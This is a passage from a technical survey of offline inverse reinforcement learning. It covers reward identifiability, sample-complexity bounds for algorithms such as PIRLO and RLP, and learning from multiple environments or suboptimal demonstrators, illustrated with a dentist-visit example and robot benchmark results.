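PIRLO (the P stands for "pessimistic") replaces each estimate with a range. It allows every transition model whose probabilities differ from the estimated ones, added up over all next states, by no more than

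$$b = \sqrt{\frac{2\beta}{N}}, \qquad \beta = \ln\frac{4Z}{\delta} + (S_{\max}-1)\,\ln\!\Big[e\Big(1+\frac{N}{S_{\max}-1}\Big)\Big].$$

$N$ is the number of times people took the action in that state at that stage, and $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of error. $Z$ is the number of combinations of state, action and stage in the second dataset, and $S_{\max}$ is the largest number of states that appear at any one stage. PIRLO also assumes that the expert's actions lead only to states that appear in the records.

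In the dentist example, $Z = 4$ and $S_{\max} = 2$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and toothache after every skip, the range is so wide that the first four skips do not narrow $q$ at all. The lower bound passes one third at the eleventh skip, whereas the earlier calculation needed only three skips. PIRLO needs more because its ranges cover all the actions at once and stay valid however often the observer checks the data, while the earlier bound covers one action and a number of skips fixed in advance.

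Testing a reward exactly against all the allowed models is hard because the unknown probabilities multiply future values that also depend on unknown probabilities. PIRLO therefore simplifies the comparison in step 4. To class a reward as certain, it compares the lowest Q-value of the expert's action with the highest Q-value of each alternative, even if no single environment could produce both. It rules a reward out only if the highest Q-value of the expert's action is below the lowest Q-value of some alternative. This simplification can only leave more rewards undecided than the exact test would. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the rewards that PIRLO classes as certain fit, and none of those it rules out do.

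### How many records are enough?

Lazzati and colleagues prove how much data each algorithm needs to estimate the sub- and super-feasible sets to within an error $\varepsilon$. They measure the error by how far a reward in either set, the true one or the estimate, can be from the nearest reward in the other. For IRLO, the following numbers of trajectories from the expert ($n_E$) and from the behavioural policy ($n_b$) are enough, where $\widetilde{\mathcal{O}}$ leaves out constants and slowly growing logarithmic factors:

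$$n_E = \widetilde{\mathcal{O}}\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho_E}}\right), \qquad n_b = \widetilde{\mathcal{O}}\left(\frac{H^3 Z \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + S_{\max}\Big) + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho_b}}\right).$$

Here $\rho_E$ is the probability of the rarest state the expert visits, and $\rho_b$ is the probability of the rarest state-action pair the behavioural policy reaches.

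The number of expert trajectories needed does not depend on the required accuracy $\varepsilon$, because seeing a deterministic expert in a state once reveals its action there. Lazzati and colleagues add up the probabilities of missing each of the expert's states and require the sum to be at most $\delta/4$. If the expert's path contains ten states and the rarest has a one in ten chance of appearing in each trajectory, then 64 trajectories are enough for $\delta = 0.05$.

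The number of behavioural trajectories does depend on $\varepsilon$, and it also grows with the horizon and with the variety of actions that people try. PIRLO's guarantee costs a further term,

$$\widetilde{\mathcal{O}}\left(\frac{H^6 \ln(1/\delta)}{\rho_{bE}\,\varepsilon^2}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + S_{\max}\Big)\right),$$

where $\rho_{bE}$ is the smallest probability with which the behavioural policy takes any of the expert's own state-action pairs. People who rarely do what the expert does are therefore an expensive source of data. Lazzati and colleagues do not prove matching lower bounds, so a better algorithm might need far fewer records.

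The bounds measure progress towards the sub- and super-feasible sets, not towards the true reward. If the expert's trajectories are the only data, the bound for IRLO does not depend on the number of actions, because the data contain nothing about the other actions and the algorithm has less to estimate. The algorithm can therefore estimate these sets quickly and still be unable to identify the reward.

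Lazzati and colleagues also suggest ignoring actions whose probability in the data falls below some threshold, and treating them as untried. The algorithm then needs fewer records but leaves more rewards undecided. In the dentist example, this would be a poor trade-off if people rarely stayed home, because the few skipped visits are the only evidence of whether the true reward fits.

### Pessimism about the reward itself

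Zhao and colleagues instead deal with missing data by trying to learn the whole formula that turns any choice of state values $V$ and shortfalls $g$ into a reward that fits. Their data are trajectories of a behavioural policy with a label from the expert at each step. The label either gives the action the expert would take in that state or indicates whether the recorded action is one the expert would take. An expert's own trajectories need no extra labels.

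Their algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), estimates the transition probabilities $\hat p$ and the expert's actions by counting. It then computes

$$\hat r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} \hat p_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') - g_h(s,a) - b_h(s,a),$$

where the penalty $b_h(s,a)$ is larger for actions that appear less often in the data. With high probability, the penalty outweighs the estimation error everywhere, so the estimated reward is never higher than the one the true formula gives for the same $V$ and $g$. Without the penalty, an action could look attractive merely because of an estimation error, and an agent trained on the reward might choose it.

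Suppose we have only the appointment records. Let the values be 2 for the start, 3 for healthy and 0 for toothache, with a shortfall of 2 for staying home. If staying home causes toothache, the true formula gives it a reward of $2 - 0 - 2 = 0$. If staying home is harmless, the formula gives $2 - 3 - 2 = -3$. The records are the same in both cases, so an estimate that is not too high in either case must be −3 or lower. The visit keeps a reward of about −1. RLP therefore gives staying home a lower reward than the visit, as the bitter lesson requires of any reward that is certain to fit.

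Zhao and colleagues measure coverage by comparing the behavioural policy with a policy that the observer wants to evaluate. Their concentrability condition is

$$\frac{1}{HS}\sum_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\text{eval}}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{b}}(s,a)} \;\le\; C^{\star},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $d_h^{\text{eval}}(s,a)$ is how often the evaluated policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at stage $h$, and $d_h^{\text{b}}(s,a)$ is the same frequency for the behavioural policy. A ratio of 0/0 counts as zero. The coefficient $C^{\star}$ comes from ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where, as Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, explains, a large value means that the learner needs more data, and an infinite one makes consistent improvement of a policy impossible without further assumptions.

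Suppose people in the second dataset stay home one time in ten. To evaluate the policy of always staying home, we divide 1 by 0.1 at each of the two stages, which gives an average of $20/6$, or 3.3. The average for always going is 0.37, so the observer needs about nine times as much data to evaluate staying home to the same accuracy. With the expert's records alone, the ratio for staying home is 1/0, so no amount of data is enough.

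The number of trajectories that RLP needs is of the order of

$$\frac{H^4 S\, C^{\star} \log\mathcal{N}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for small $\varepsilon$, where $\log\mathcal{N}$ reflects how many choices of $V$ the observer wants to cover and grows at most about as fast as the number of states. For trajectories from the expert alone, evaluated on the expert's own policy, $C^{\star}$ is 1 and $H^4$ improves to $H^3$. Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $H^2 S\,C^{\star}\min\{S,A\}/\varepsilon^2$ for the general case, where $A$ is the number of actions. The two bounds agree, apart from the horizon and logarithmic factors, when there are at least as many actions as states, but many problems have far fewer.

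They conclude from the similarity to the rates for ordinary offline learning that inverse reinforcement learning is "no harder than standard RL" in this setting. This is compatible with the bitter lesson because the theorem compares the estimated and true rewards for the same $V$ and $g$, and does not identify which values and shortfalls are the expert's own. The theorem also measures the error only along the evaluated policy, so if that is the expert's policy, a large error in the reward for staying home does not count.

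Lazzati and colleagues object that RLP's rewards may make the expert only approximately optimal, and that even this requires the behavioural policy to cover the expert's well enough. An observer can make the expert exactly optimal without any transition data by assigning a reward of 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others. The objection is fair if the goal is to certify rewards. PIRLO is better suited to that goal because it leaves a reward undecided when the data are insufficient, instead of lowering the reward for untried actions. RLP is for a user who already has values and shortfalls in mind and wants a reward that is safe to train on in the same environment.

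### Ten drivers on a simulated highway

The highway test described earlier shows how these requirements apply to real behaviour. The behavioural dataset pooled the ten drivers' records. Each trajectory had 400 stages, and at each stage the driver could turn left, turn right or continue forward on a three-lane road. Each of the 80 states recorded whether the way was free on the left, on the right and in front, whether the car was changing lane, and which of five speed bands it was in.

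| Reward | Drivers for whom it is possible | Drivers for whom it is certain to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for the driver's own actions | 10 | 10 |
| Hand-written driving reward | 6 | 0 |
| Negation of the hand-written reward | 0 | 0 |

The hand-written reward was only loosely based on an earlier analysis of the same drivers, so perhaps it failed for four of them because they wanted something else.

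The coarse states are another possible explanation. Lazzati and colleagues report that merging situations into 80 states made the drivers' behaviour look more random, because a driver who reacted to a detail missing from the states appeared to act differently in the same state. PIRLO assumes the expert is deterministic and takes one recorded action as the driver's choice in each state and stage. If a driver's actions varied, that action may not have been the usual one.

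The cloning reward's perfect score also needs a caveat, because the researchers removed some samples from the pooled data. In these samples, a driver's action led to a state that was missing from that driver's own records, so PIRLO had no record of what the driver would do next. The researchers note that the cloning reward would not have been certain to fit if these samples had been kept.

Too little data could explain why PIRLO never classed the driving reward as certain. The published algorithm estimates transitions separately for each stage, which makes $400 \times 80 \times 3 = 96{,}000$ combinations of stage, state and action. One trajectory passes through at most 400 of them. Pooling data from several drivers also adds little about actions that all of them avoid. For example, if none of them pulls out in front of a faster car, the pooled data don't show what happens when someone does.

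## Do more environments or more demonstrators settle the reward?

Even complete records from one environment do not determine the toothpaste forecast, because the expert's choices there depend on a single number, the difference between the two totals. In a second environment, the same rewards combine into a different number.

As before, $q$ is the probability that staying home leads to toothache, $c$ is the cost of a visit and $b$ is the benefit of health. Visiting then beats staying home by

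$$q\,b - c,$$

which is $3q - 1$ under the true reward. Changing $q$ changes how much the benefit counts and leaves the cost alone.

### An expert who varies, in two towns

Suppose a soft-optimal person at temperature 1 moves from a town where staying home always leads to toothache to one with fluoridated water, where it does so half the time. They keep 88 per cent of their appointments in the first town and 62 per cent in the second. The log-odds are 2 and 0.5, so

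$$b - c = 2, \qquad 0.5\,b - c = 0.5.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $b = 3$, and then $c = 1$. The three rewards that matched the behaviour in the first town equally well predict different visit rates in the second: 62 per cent for the true reward, 73 per cent for the reward that depends only on the outcome, and 88 per cent for the shaped reward. The observer can now also forecast that the toothpaste will reduce the visit rate to 27 per cent. The only freedom left is to add a constant to all the rewards at a stage.

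A difference in patience would also have worked. Someone who stayed in the first town but gave the second stage half its weight would have log-odds of $0.5 \times 3 - 1 = 0.5$, and the observer would get the same pair of equations.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for discounted problems. One environment leaves one free value per state, so a change to the reward can escape notice in two environments only if it is potential shaping in both. That requires functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ of the state such that, for every state and action,

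$$w(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\beta \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s').$$

Constant functions always solve this. If every solution has at least one of the two functions constant, then at most one reward fits both experts, up to a constant.

It is hard to tell by inspection whether a pair of environments meets this condition. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent one that a computer can check. For each action $a$, let $P_a$ and $\tilde P_a$ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

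$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \beta P_{a_1} & I - \tilde\beta \tilde P_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \beta P_{a_k} & I - \tilde\beta \tilde P_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1,$$

where $n$ is the number of states and $k$ the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, the matrix has 40 rows and 20 columns, and its rank must be 19. Constants rule out a rank of 20.

The condition often holds. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. In a grid of 100 squares, raising the chance that a move goes astray from 20 to 40 per cent was enough to meet the condition. Changing only the discount factor also worked.

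### Rewards that no number of experts can reveal

The condition always fails if part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions. Rolland and colleagues call such a part an exogenous variable and prove that it prevents identification however many experts are observed, even if it behaves differently in each environment.

Suppose, for example, that we add a bonus for every sunny day to someone's reward. No action affects the weather, so the expected total of these bonuses is the same under every policy, and the person's choices do not change. Their behaviour therefore cannot show how much they like sunshine. This ambiguity does not affect forecasts of their behaviour until the person has a choice that changes how much sun they see, such as moving abroad.

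Prior knowledge about the form of the reward can make it identifiable when demonstrations alone do not. Rolland and colleagues tested a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity drifts up and down independently of that choice. With 400 states, identification required a rank of 799, but the rank was 552. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. With that assumption, two experts were enough to recover all three weights exactly, with no free constant.

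### Forecasts that need less than the reward

An observer who wants to predict behaviour in one new environment may not need to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues ask when every reward that fits two experts leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment. The third environment adds $n$ unknown values to the equations. If it raises the rank of the matrix by exactly $n$, the new equations determine only those values. A third expert would then reveal nothing more about the reward, so the remaining ambiguity cannot affect the prediction. If the rank rises by more than $n$, some reward fits both experts but gives the wrong policy in the third environment.

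In one experiment, an agent moves on a grid where a random wind pushes it. The agent's actions do not affect the wind, so the reward is not identifiable. Demonstrations from four experts who faced different wind distributions were still enough to train an optimal agent for any other wind distribution, and adding more experts did not improve the result.

### When two environments are too alike

In the dentist example, the estimated benefit $b$ is the difference between the two towns' log-odds divided by the difference between their values of $q$. If the values of $q$ are close, the divisor is small, so any error in the log-odds causes a larger error in $b$. With a thousand appointments in each town, the typical error in $b$ is about 0.23 when $q$ is 1 in one town and 0.5 in the other, but about 1.3 when the values are 1 and 0.9. If the towns are identical, the second equation repeats the first,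 and $b$ cannot be determined.

Errors in the estimated transitions can make the reward look identified when it is not. Suppose $q$ is 0.9 in both towns but the observer estimates 0.91 and 0.89. The two equations then appear to have a unique solution, but only because of the estimation errors. The rank condition can mislead in the same way, since small errors nearly always raise the rank of a rank-deficient matrix.

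Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safer test. If each estimated transition matrix is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, the rank condition holds for the true environments whenever the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds

$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\beta,\tilde\beta).$$

Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The smallest is near zero here because of the constants. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the threshold is about 0.025.

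### Deterministic experts in several environments

Suppose the observer can watch the same person in towns with different values of $q$, and knows each value. If the person always takes the better action, each town gives an inequality instead of an equation. A visit means that $c \le q\,b$, and staying home means that $c \ge q\,b$.

| Chance of toothache after staying home | Choice | Conclusion |
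|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Visit | $c \le 0.5\,b$ |
| 0.25 | Stay home | $c \ge 0.25\,b$ |
| 0.375 | Visit | $c \le 0.375\,b$ |
| 0.3125 | Stay home | $c \ge 0.3125\,b$ |
| 0.34375 | Visit | $c \le 0.34375\,b$ |

The first two rows imply $0.25\,b \le 0.5\,b$, so $b$ cannot be negative, and neither can $c$. This rules out the negated reward and the reward of the person who enjoys the dentist's chair. If $b$ is positive, the ratio $c/b$ lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further town, chosen halfway between the current bounds, halves the interval around the true ratio of one third. Eight more towns would narrow it to less than 0.001.

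*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a general method for rewards that depend only on the state, assuming the experimenter can set the transitions freely. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. By adjusting the odds of all these gambles at once, the experimenter can determine every reward to within $\varepsilon$ using on the order of $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ experiments, where $d$ is the number of states.

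The recovered rewards are scaled from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. No experiment of this kind can determine the original scale or starting point, or rule out a constant reward.

Few experimenters have such control. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze but cannot teleport a mouse between corners. The paper therefore also analyses a rule that picks, from a limited list of environments, the one guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of remaining rewards. If some strategy can eliminate a given volume with $n$ experiments, this rule comes within $\varepsilon$ of that volume in about $n\ln(V/\varepsilon)$ experiments, where $V$ is an upper bound on the total volume. In simulated mazes where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none, the best single-maze method misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

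All this assumes that the observer knows where the rejected actions lead. If the only data are the person's own records from the first two towns in the table, the "bitter lesson" applies to each set. In the first town, a reward is certain to fit only if the visit is at least as pleasant as staying home. In the second, where the person stays home, the reverse must hold. Adding the second town therefore leaves only rewards that make the two actions equally pleasant, and the remaining inequalities show that these rewards must also value health and toothache equally.

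### Adding a reward of known size

An observer can recover the scale by adding a known amount to the reward. Suppose the dentist's patient lives in the town where $q = 1$ and receives a payment $m$ for staying home. They keep visiting as long as $c + m \le b$, so if they stop when $m$ passes 2, then $b - c = 2$. Since $c/b = 1/3$, it follows that $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, in units of the payment.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build this into the problem. A person faces a series of tasks, and the reward in each is the sum of a known part specific to that task and an unknown part that is the same in every task. In parallel parking, for example, the known part might reward getting into the space, and the unknown part might reward courtesy towards other drivers. Two versions of the unknown part lead to the same optimal behaviour in every task only if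 they differ by a constant. If the learner may choose the tasks, on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ demonstrations are enough, however many states there are, because each demonstration can test all the states at once.

The guarantee is weaker when the learner has no say over the tasks, which is closer to the position of someone with old records. Amin and colleagues let the learner propose a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one whenever the proposal falls more than $\varepsilon$ short. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Each correction cuts the ellipsoid through the centre, so the number of mistakes cannot exceed

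$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of unknown rewards. For nine unknown rewards and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 860. No algorithm can do better in the worst case than order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

A learner can stop making mistakes without having identified the reward. If the same task keeps coming up, the learner can copy a single demonstration each time and learn nothing more about the reward. A learner who can change the task's reward but not the environment may also fail to identify the original reward. For example, if every policy leads to the same amount of sunshine, adding rewards for other things will not reveal the reward for sunshine.

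### What a worse demonstrator adds

The observer may instead have records of less skilled people in the same environment. A racing team, for instance, has data from test drivers and juniors as well as professionals. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, assume that one demonstrator is optimal and that the observer knows an upper bound $\xi$ on how far each of the others is from optimal.

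In the dentist example with $q = 1$, suppose a second person has the same reward but always stays home, and the observer knows that staying home loses them at most 2 compared with acting optimally. The optimal person's visits show that $b - c \ge 0$, and the limit on the second person's loss shows that $b - c \le 2$. This rules out the doubled reward, for which $b - c = 4$.

The general result has the same form. Every reward that fits the optimal expert corresponds to a choice of state values and shortfalls. Poiani and colleagues show that, for each extra demonstrator, the shortfalls of the actions that the demonstrator takes and the expert rejects may add up to at most $\xi$ along the demonstrator's path. A demonstrator who acts just like the expert therefore doesn't narrow the set of possible rewards, and neither does one whose $\xi$ is very large.

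The state values are no more constrained than before. The reward of the person who enjoys the dentist's chair has $c = -1$ and $b = 0$, so $b - c = 1$ and that reward passes both tests. The observer therefore still cannot predict whether the toothpaste will end the visits. A second environment can show why the rejected actions are bad, while a worse demonstrator in the same environment only limits how bad they can be.

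The second person's records also include what happens after staying home, but Poiani and colleagues don't need this because their learner can sample the result of any action at will. They find that the extra demonstrators make estimation statistically harder than with one expert, even though the set of rewards is smaller.

### When nobody is optimal

In their 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues drop the optimal demonstrator. Each of $K$ people has a stated error bound $\varepsilon^k$, and the observer keeps the rewards under which everyone stays within their bound:

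$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}) = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K} \Big\{\, r : \max_{d} r\cdot d \;-\; r\cdot d^k \le \varepsilon^k \,\Big\}.$$

Here $d^k$ contains person $k$'s visit frequencies, and rewards are again non-negative and sum to one. If every $\varepsilon^k$ were zero, this set would be an intersection of the cones described earlier.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards, and shrinks it exactly when the new demonstrator's bound $\varepsilon'$ is below their largest shortfall under any reward still in the set. A simpler sufficient condition is $\varepsilon' < \alpha/Z$, where $Z$ is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and $\alpha$ is the share of time the new one spends elsewhere. This is sufficient because the set contains the reward that assigns $1/Z$ to each pair already visited and zero to all others. Under that reward, every earlier demonstrator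 is optimal and the new one falls short by $\alpha/Z$. If earlier demonstrators visited 30 pairs and the new one spends 60 per cent of the time outside them, any bound below $0.6/30 = 0.02$ shrinks the set.

Shrinking the set is useful only if it shrinks towards the right rewards. Kim and colleagues measure this by the gap, which is the largest shortfall that the truly optimal behaviour $d^\star$ has under any remaining reward. Their first bound is

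$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \min_{(d,\,\varepsilon)} \big\{ \lVert d - d^\star \rVert_1 + \varepsilon \big\},$$

where $(d, \varepsilon)$ ranges over all weighted averages of the demonstrators and their error bounds. The guarantee is strong if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small average error bound. Averaging does not cancel errors, however, so if everyone's bound is at least 0.1, this guarantee can't go below 0.1.

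The second bound needs no near-optimal demonstrator. Consider a wrong reward $\tilde r$, under which the optimal behaviour falls more than $\delta$ short. Suppose some person $k$ does worse than the optimal behaviour even under $\tilde r$, by more than $\varepsilon^k - \delta$. That person then falls more than $\delta + (\varepsilon^k - \delta) = \varepsilon^k$ short of the best total, so their error bound rules $\tilde r$ out. If the demonstrators include such a person for every wrong reward, the gap is at most $\delta$. (The theorem states the condition through a reference reward that fits the optimal behaviour and brings person $k$ within $\delta$ of their bound.)

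This argument works only if people fail in different ways. It doesn't help in the dentist example, where the only way to fail is to stay home too often. Under a wrong reward that favours staying home, people who skip visits do better than those who always go.

### Tests against likelihood and rankings

The usual way to handle demonstrators of differing reliability is to fit one soft-optimal model to all of them, with a higher temperature for the less reliable. Kim and colleagues construct a case where this maximum-entropy method fails. One person almost always takes the better of two actions, while a crowd always takes the worse. By the formula in their proof, if the good demonstrator has temperature 1 and each crowd member has temperature 10, a crowd of 13 is enough for the fitted reward to rate the worse action higher by at least 0.5. The crowd has no effect on the feasible-set method,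 because a bound of 1 on each of its members excludes no rewards.

Their counterexample for ranking methods has three actions. One demonstrator takes the best action, two nearly always take the middle one, and a fourth takes the worst. The method learns only that each of the first three demonstrators is better than the fourth. Two of these comparisons favour the middle action and one favours the best, so the most likely reward function assigns all the reward to the middle action. This example is less damaging, because one more comparison, between the best demonstrator and one of the middle pair, would give the best action the highest reward.

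The experiments used less extreme data, from demonstrators who each knew only some of the 20 shortcuts on a 20 by 20 grid. The table shows the average shortfall of the policy that is optimal under the recovered reward.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more shortcut than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more shortcut than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
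| Each knows a single, different shortcut | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different shortcut | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most informative, because no demonstrator there is close to optimal. However, a constant reward would get a perfect score of zero on this measure. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by selecting a reward from the feasible set under which the demonstrators outperform a deliberately poor policy by as much as possible, so part of the result comes from this extra assumption.

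They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to judge solutions to arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one tool and made dummy calls in place of the other four. The trained model preferred the correct solution to a nearly correct one 63.7 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent a constant reward would score. In this test the model learned the shortfall of each action directly, without dividing it into immediate and future reward.

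### Are the error bounds and the shared reward known?

An error bound depends on the unknown reward. Someone who keeps nine out of ten dentist appointments loses 0.2 on average under the true reward and 0.4 under the doubled reward. To state the bound, an observer must already know roughly how much a missed visit matters.

With a bound of 0.2, this person's behaviour implies that visiting is better than staying home by at most 2, or worse by at most 0.22. If the observer sets the bound at 0.1, the upper limit falls to 1 and excludes the true reward. The data would not reveal this mistake, because the constant reward fits however unrealistic the bounds are, so the set of rewards that fit is never empty. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while watching performance on separate validation data, and they list the lack of a more principled method as a limitation.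 Knowing that one demonstrator beats another by at least a certain margin would exclude the constant reward, but that knowledge also has to come from outside the records.

Methods that combine people or environments also assume that the reward is the same throughout. Suppose the second town has a different person, who dreads the dentist more and has $c = 2$ and $b = 3$. Their log-odds are $-0.5$, and combining them with the first person's log-odds of 2 gives $b = 5$ and $c = 3$, which matches neither person's reward. A difference in temperature also causes errors. If the second person has the true reward but a temperature of 2, an observer who assumes a temperature of 1 gets $b = 3.5$ and $c = 1.5$.

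With deterministic experts, pooling records can lead an observer to infer that health has no positive value, even though both experts value it. Suppose one expert has the true reward and visits when $q = 0.5$, while the other has $c = 1.8$ and $b = 3$ and stays home when $q = 0.55$. A single reward can explain both choices only if $0.55\,b \le c \le 0.5\,b$, which requires $b$ to be zero or negative.

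More data can expose such mistakes when there are more equations than unknowns. Two towns give two equations for $b$ and $c$, which always have a solution, but a third town might add an equation that this solution doesn't satisfy. With ten states and four actions, two soft-optimal experts supply 40 equations for 20 unknown values, so if the experts have different rewards, there will usually be no solution.

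## Why do offline algorithms perform well if the reward is not identified?

On standard benchmarks, algorithms that infer a reward from a fixed set of demonstrations often perform nearly as well as the expert, and sometimes better. This is compatible with the theory because the benchmarks measure the resulting policy's performance rather than the accuracy of the inferred reward. Researchers run the policy in the environment where the expert acted and add up the true reward it collects, which the algorithm never saw.

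In the dentist example, the highest possible return is 2, and every policy that always visits the dentist achieves it. An agent trained on the true reward always visits, but so does an agent trained on the shaped reward or on a reward for taking the expert's action. Only the first agent would stop visiting once the toothpaste became available. The benchmark uses the original environment, which doesn't have the toothpaste, so return measures how well an agent imitates the expert.

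### Two offline algorithms

Offline maximum-likelihood IRL (ML-IRL) dates from 2023. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li et al., 2024) describes its two stages. The first stage fits a world model, a set of neural networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. The training data can include transitions from less skilled policies. Where the predictions are uncertain, the algorithm applies a penalty $U(s,a) \le 0$.

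The second stage looks for the reward $r_\theta$ that makes the expert's recorded actions most likely:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_{t} \beta^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the soft-optimal policy for $r_\theta + U$ in the world model. The algorithm alternates between two small steps. It improves the policy under the current reward, then raises the reward for what the expert did and lowers it for what the current policy does in the world model.

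Zeng and colleagues prove that, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the solution's likelihood comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If the expert is soft-optimal for some reward of this form, the recovered policy is therefore close to the expert's. The theorems in the 2024 paper bound only the likelihood, although Kang describes the guarantee as a bound on the error in the reward. The theorems also require good coverage only of the state-action pairs the expert visits. This coverage is enough for imitation, but it leaves out the rejected actions, which an observer needs to narrow down the reward.

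The penalty can even explain the behaviour by itself. Suppose we fit the world model to the appointment records alone, and the penalty for staying home, which nobody has tried, is −5. At temperature 1, a reward of zero everywhere then gives a visit a probability of 99 per cent. The demonstrations are therefore about as likely under this reward as under the true one.

The tests used three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a "half-cheetah". Offline ML-IRL had 5,000 expert demonstrations, plus transitions from D4RL, a public collection of recorded runs. It had the highest average return in six of nine combinations of robot and dataset. With the half-cheetah and the dataset that best covered the expert's behaviour, it scored 11,231, against 12,175 for the expert and 4,472 for behavioural cloning. In one hopper test, it scored lower than behavioural cloning.

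The more recent *OffSim* (Ahn, Baek and colleagues, 2025) learns a world model and a reward together from 20,000 recorded transitions. The reward depends on the current and next state. Training raises it for recorded next states and lowers it for next states that the world model generates from the same recorded states and actions. A penalty on squared rewards keeps them small. The world model learns to generate next states with high rewards while staying as random as possible. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy inside the world model, with a penalty for departing from the expert's actions.

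An extended version, OffSim+, adds data from weaker policies and requires the expert's transitions to have a higher average reward than the weaker policies' transitions by a chosen margin. The last row of the table uses this version with a mix of data from a medium-quality policy and a random one.

| Robot and data | OffSim | Offline ML-IRL | Behavioural cloning | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
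| Hopper, expert | 3,637 | 3,245 | 2,795 | 3,596 |
| Walker, expert | 5,057 | 4,278 | 2,566 | 4,944 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 11,215 | 10,462 | 2,290 | 12,174 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and random | 5,437 | 7,677 | −9 | 5,035 |

When OffSim has only expert data, it learns its reward by comparing real and generated outcomes of the expert's actions, so the reward contains no evidence about whether the rejected actions were worse. The reward also depends only on the present and next state, so in the dentist example it cannot include the unpleasantness of the visit. Once the toothpaste is available, both actions lead from the start to health, so they receive the same reward. The penalty for departing from the expert's actions would then keep the agent going to the dentist.

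Ahn and colleagues also tested the learned reward directly on half-cheetah data not used in training. The average reward was 1.00 for the expert's transitions, 0.18 for the medium-quality policy's and −0.28 for the random policy's. This shows that the reward is higher for expert behaviour even in new data. But the margin requirement already imposes this order on the training datasets, and a reward for imitating the expert would produce a similar order.

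### Good scores from wrong rewards

OffSim outperformed the demonstrator with the hopper and the walker. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can do this without knowing the true reward. They studied ordinary offline reinforcement learning, in which the dataset includes rewards, and replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. In the hopper task, agents trained on wrong rewards often outperformed both the policy that collected the data and a clone of it. Some outperformed agents trained on the true reward.

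Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning that they assign low value to actions whose consequences the data do not show. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising whatever reward it has without leaving the support of the data. If every policy that stays within the data is good, the reward hardly matters. For example, the hopper's recordings stop when it falls over, so an agent has to stay upright to remain within the data for a long time.

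Data from an optimal deterministic expert are the extreme case, because an agent can stay within them only by doing what the expert does. Suppose we train a pessimistic agent on the appointment records with the negated dentist reward, under which the person hates being healthy. The records never show anyone staying home, so the agent avoids staying home, goes to every appointment and gets the full score of 2.

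The effect weakens when an agent can stay within the data in many different ways. On the hopper and walker datasets that came from a variety of policies, agents trained with wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with the true reward. The half-cheetah recordings all have the same length, so staying within the data does not favour the better runs. On most half-cheetah datasets, agents trained with wrong rewards did no better than the policy that collected the data.

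Zeng and colleagues tested the reward they recovered from one dataset by using it to label the transitions in another, more varied dataset and training new policies on the labelled data. These policies scored about as well as those trained by running the whole method on the second dataset. Since wrong rewards tend to fail on the varied hopper and walker data, this is some evidence that the recovered reward was informative. But the robots' physics stayed the same, so a shaped reward would also have passed the test.

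Li and colleagues suggest training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as a control. They measure how much the data alone contribute by

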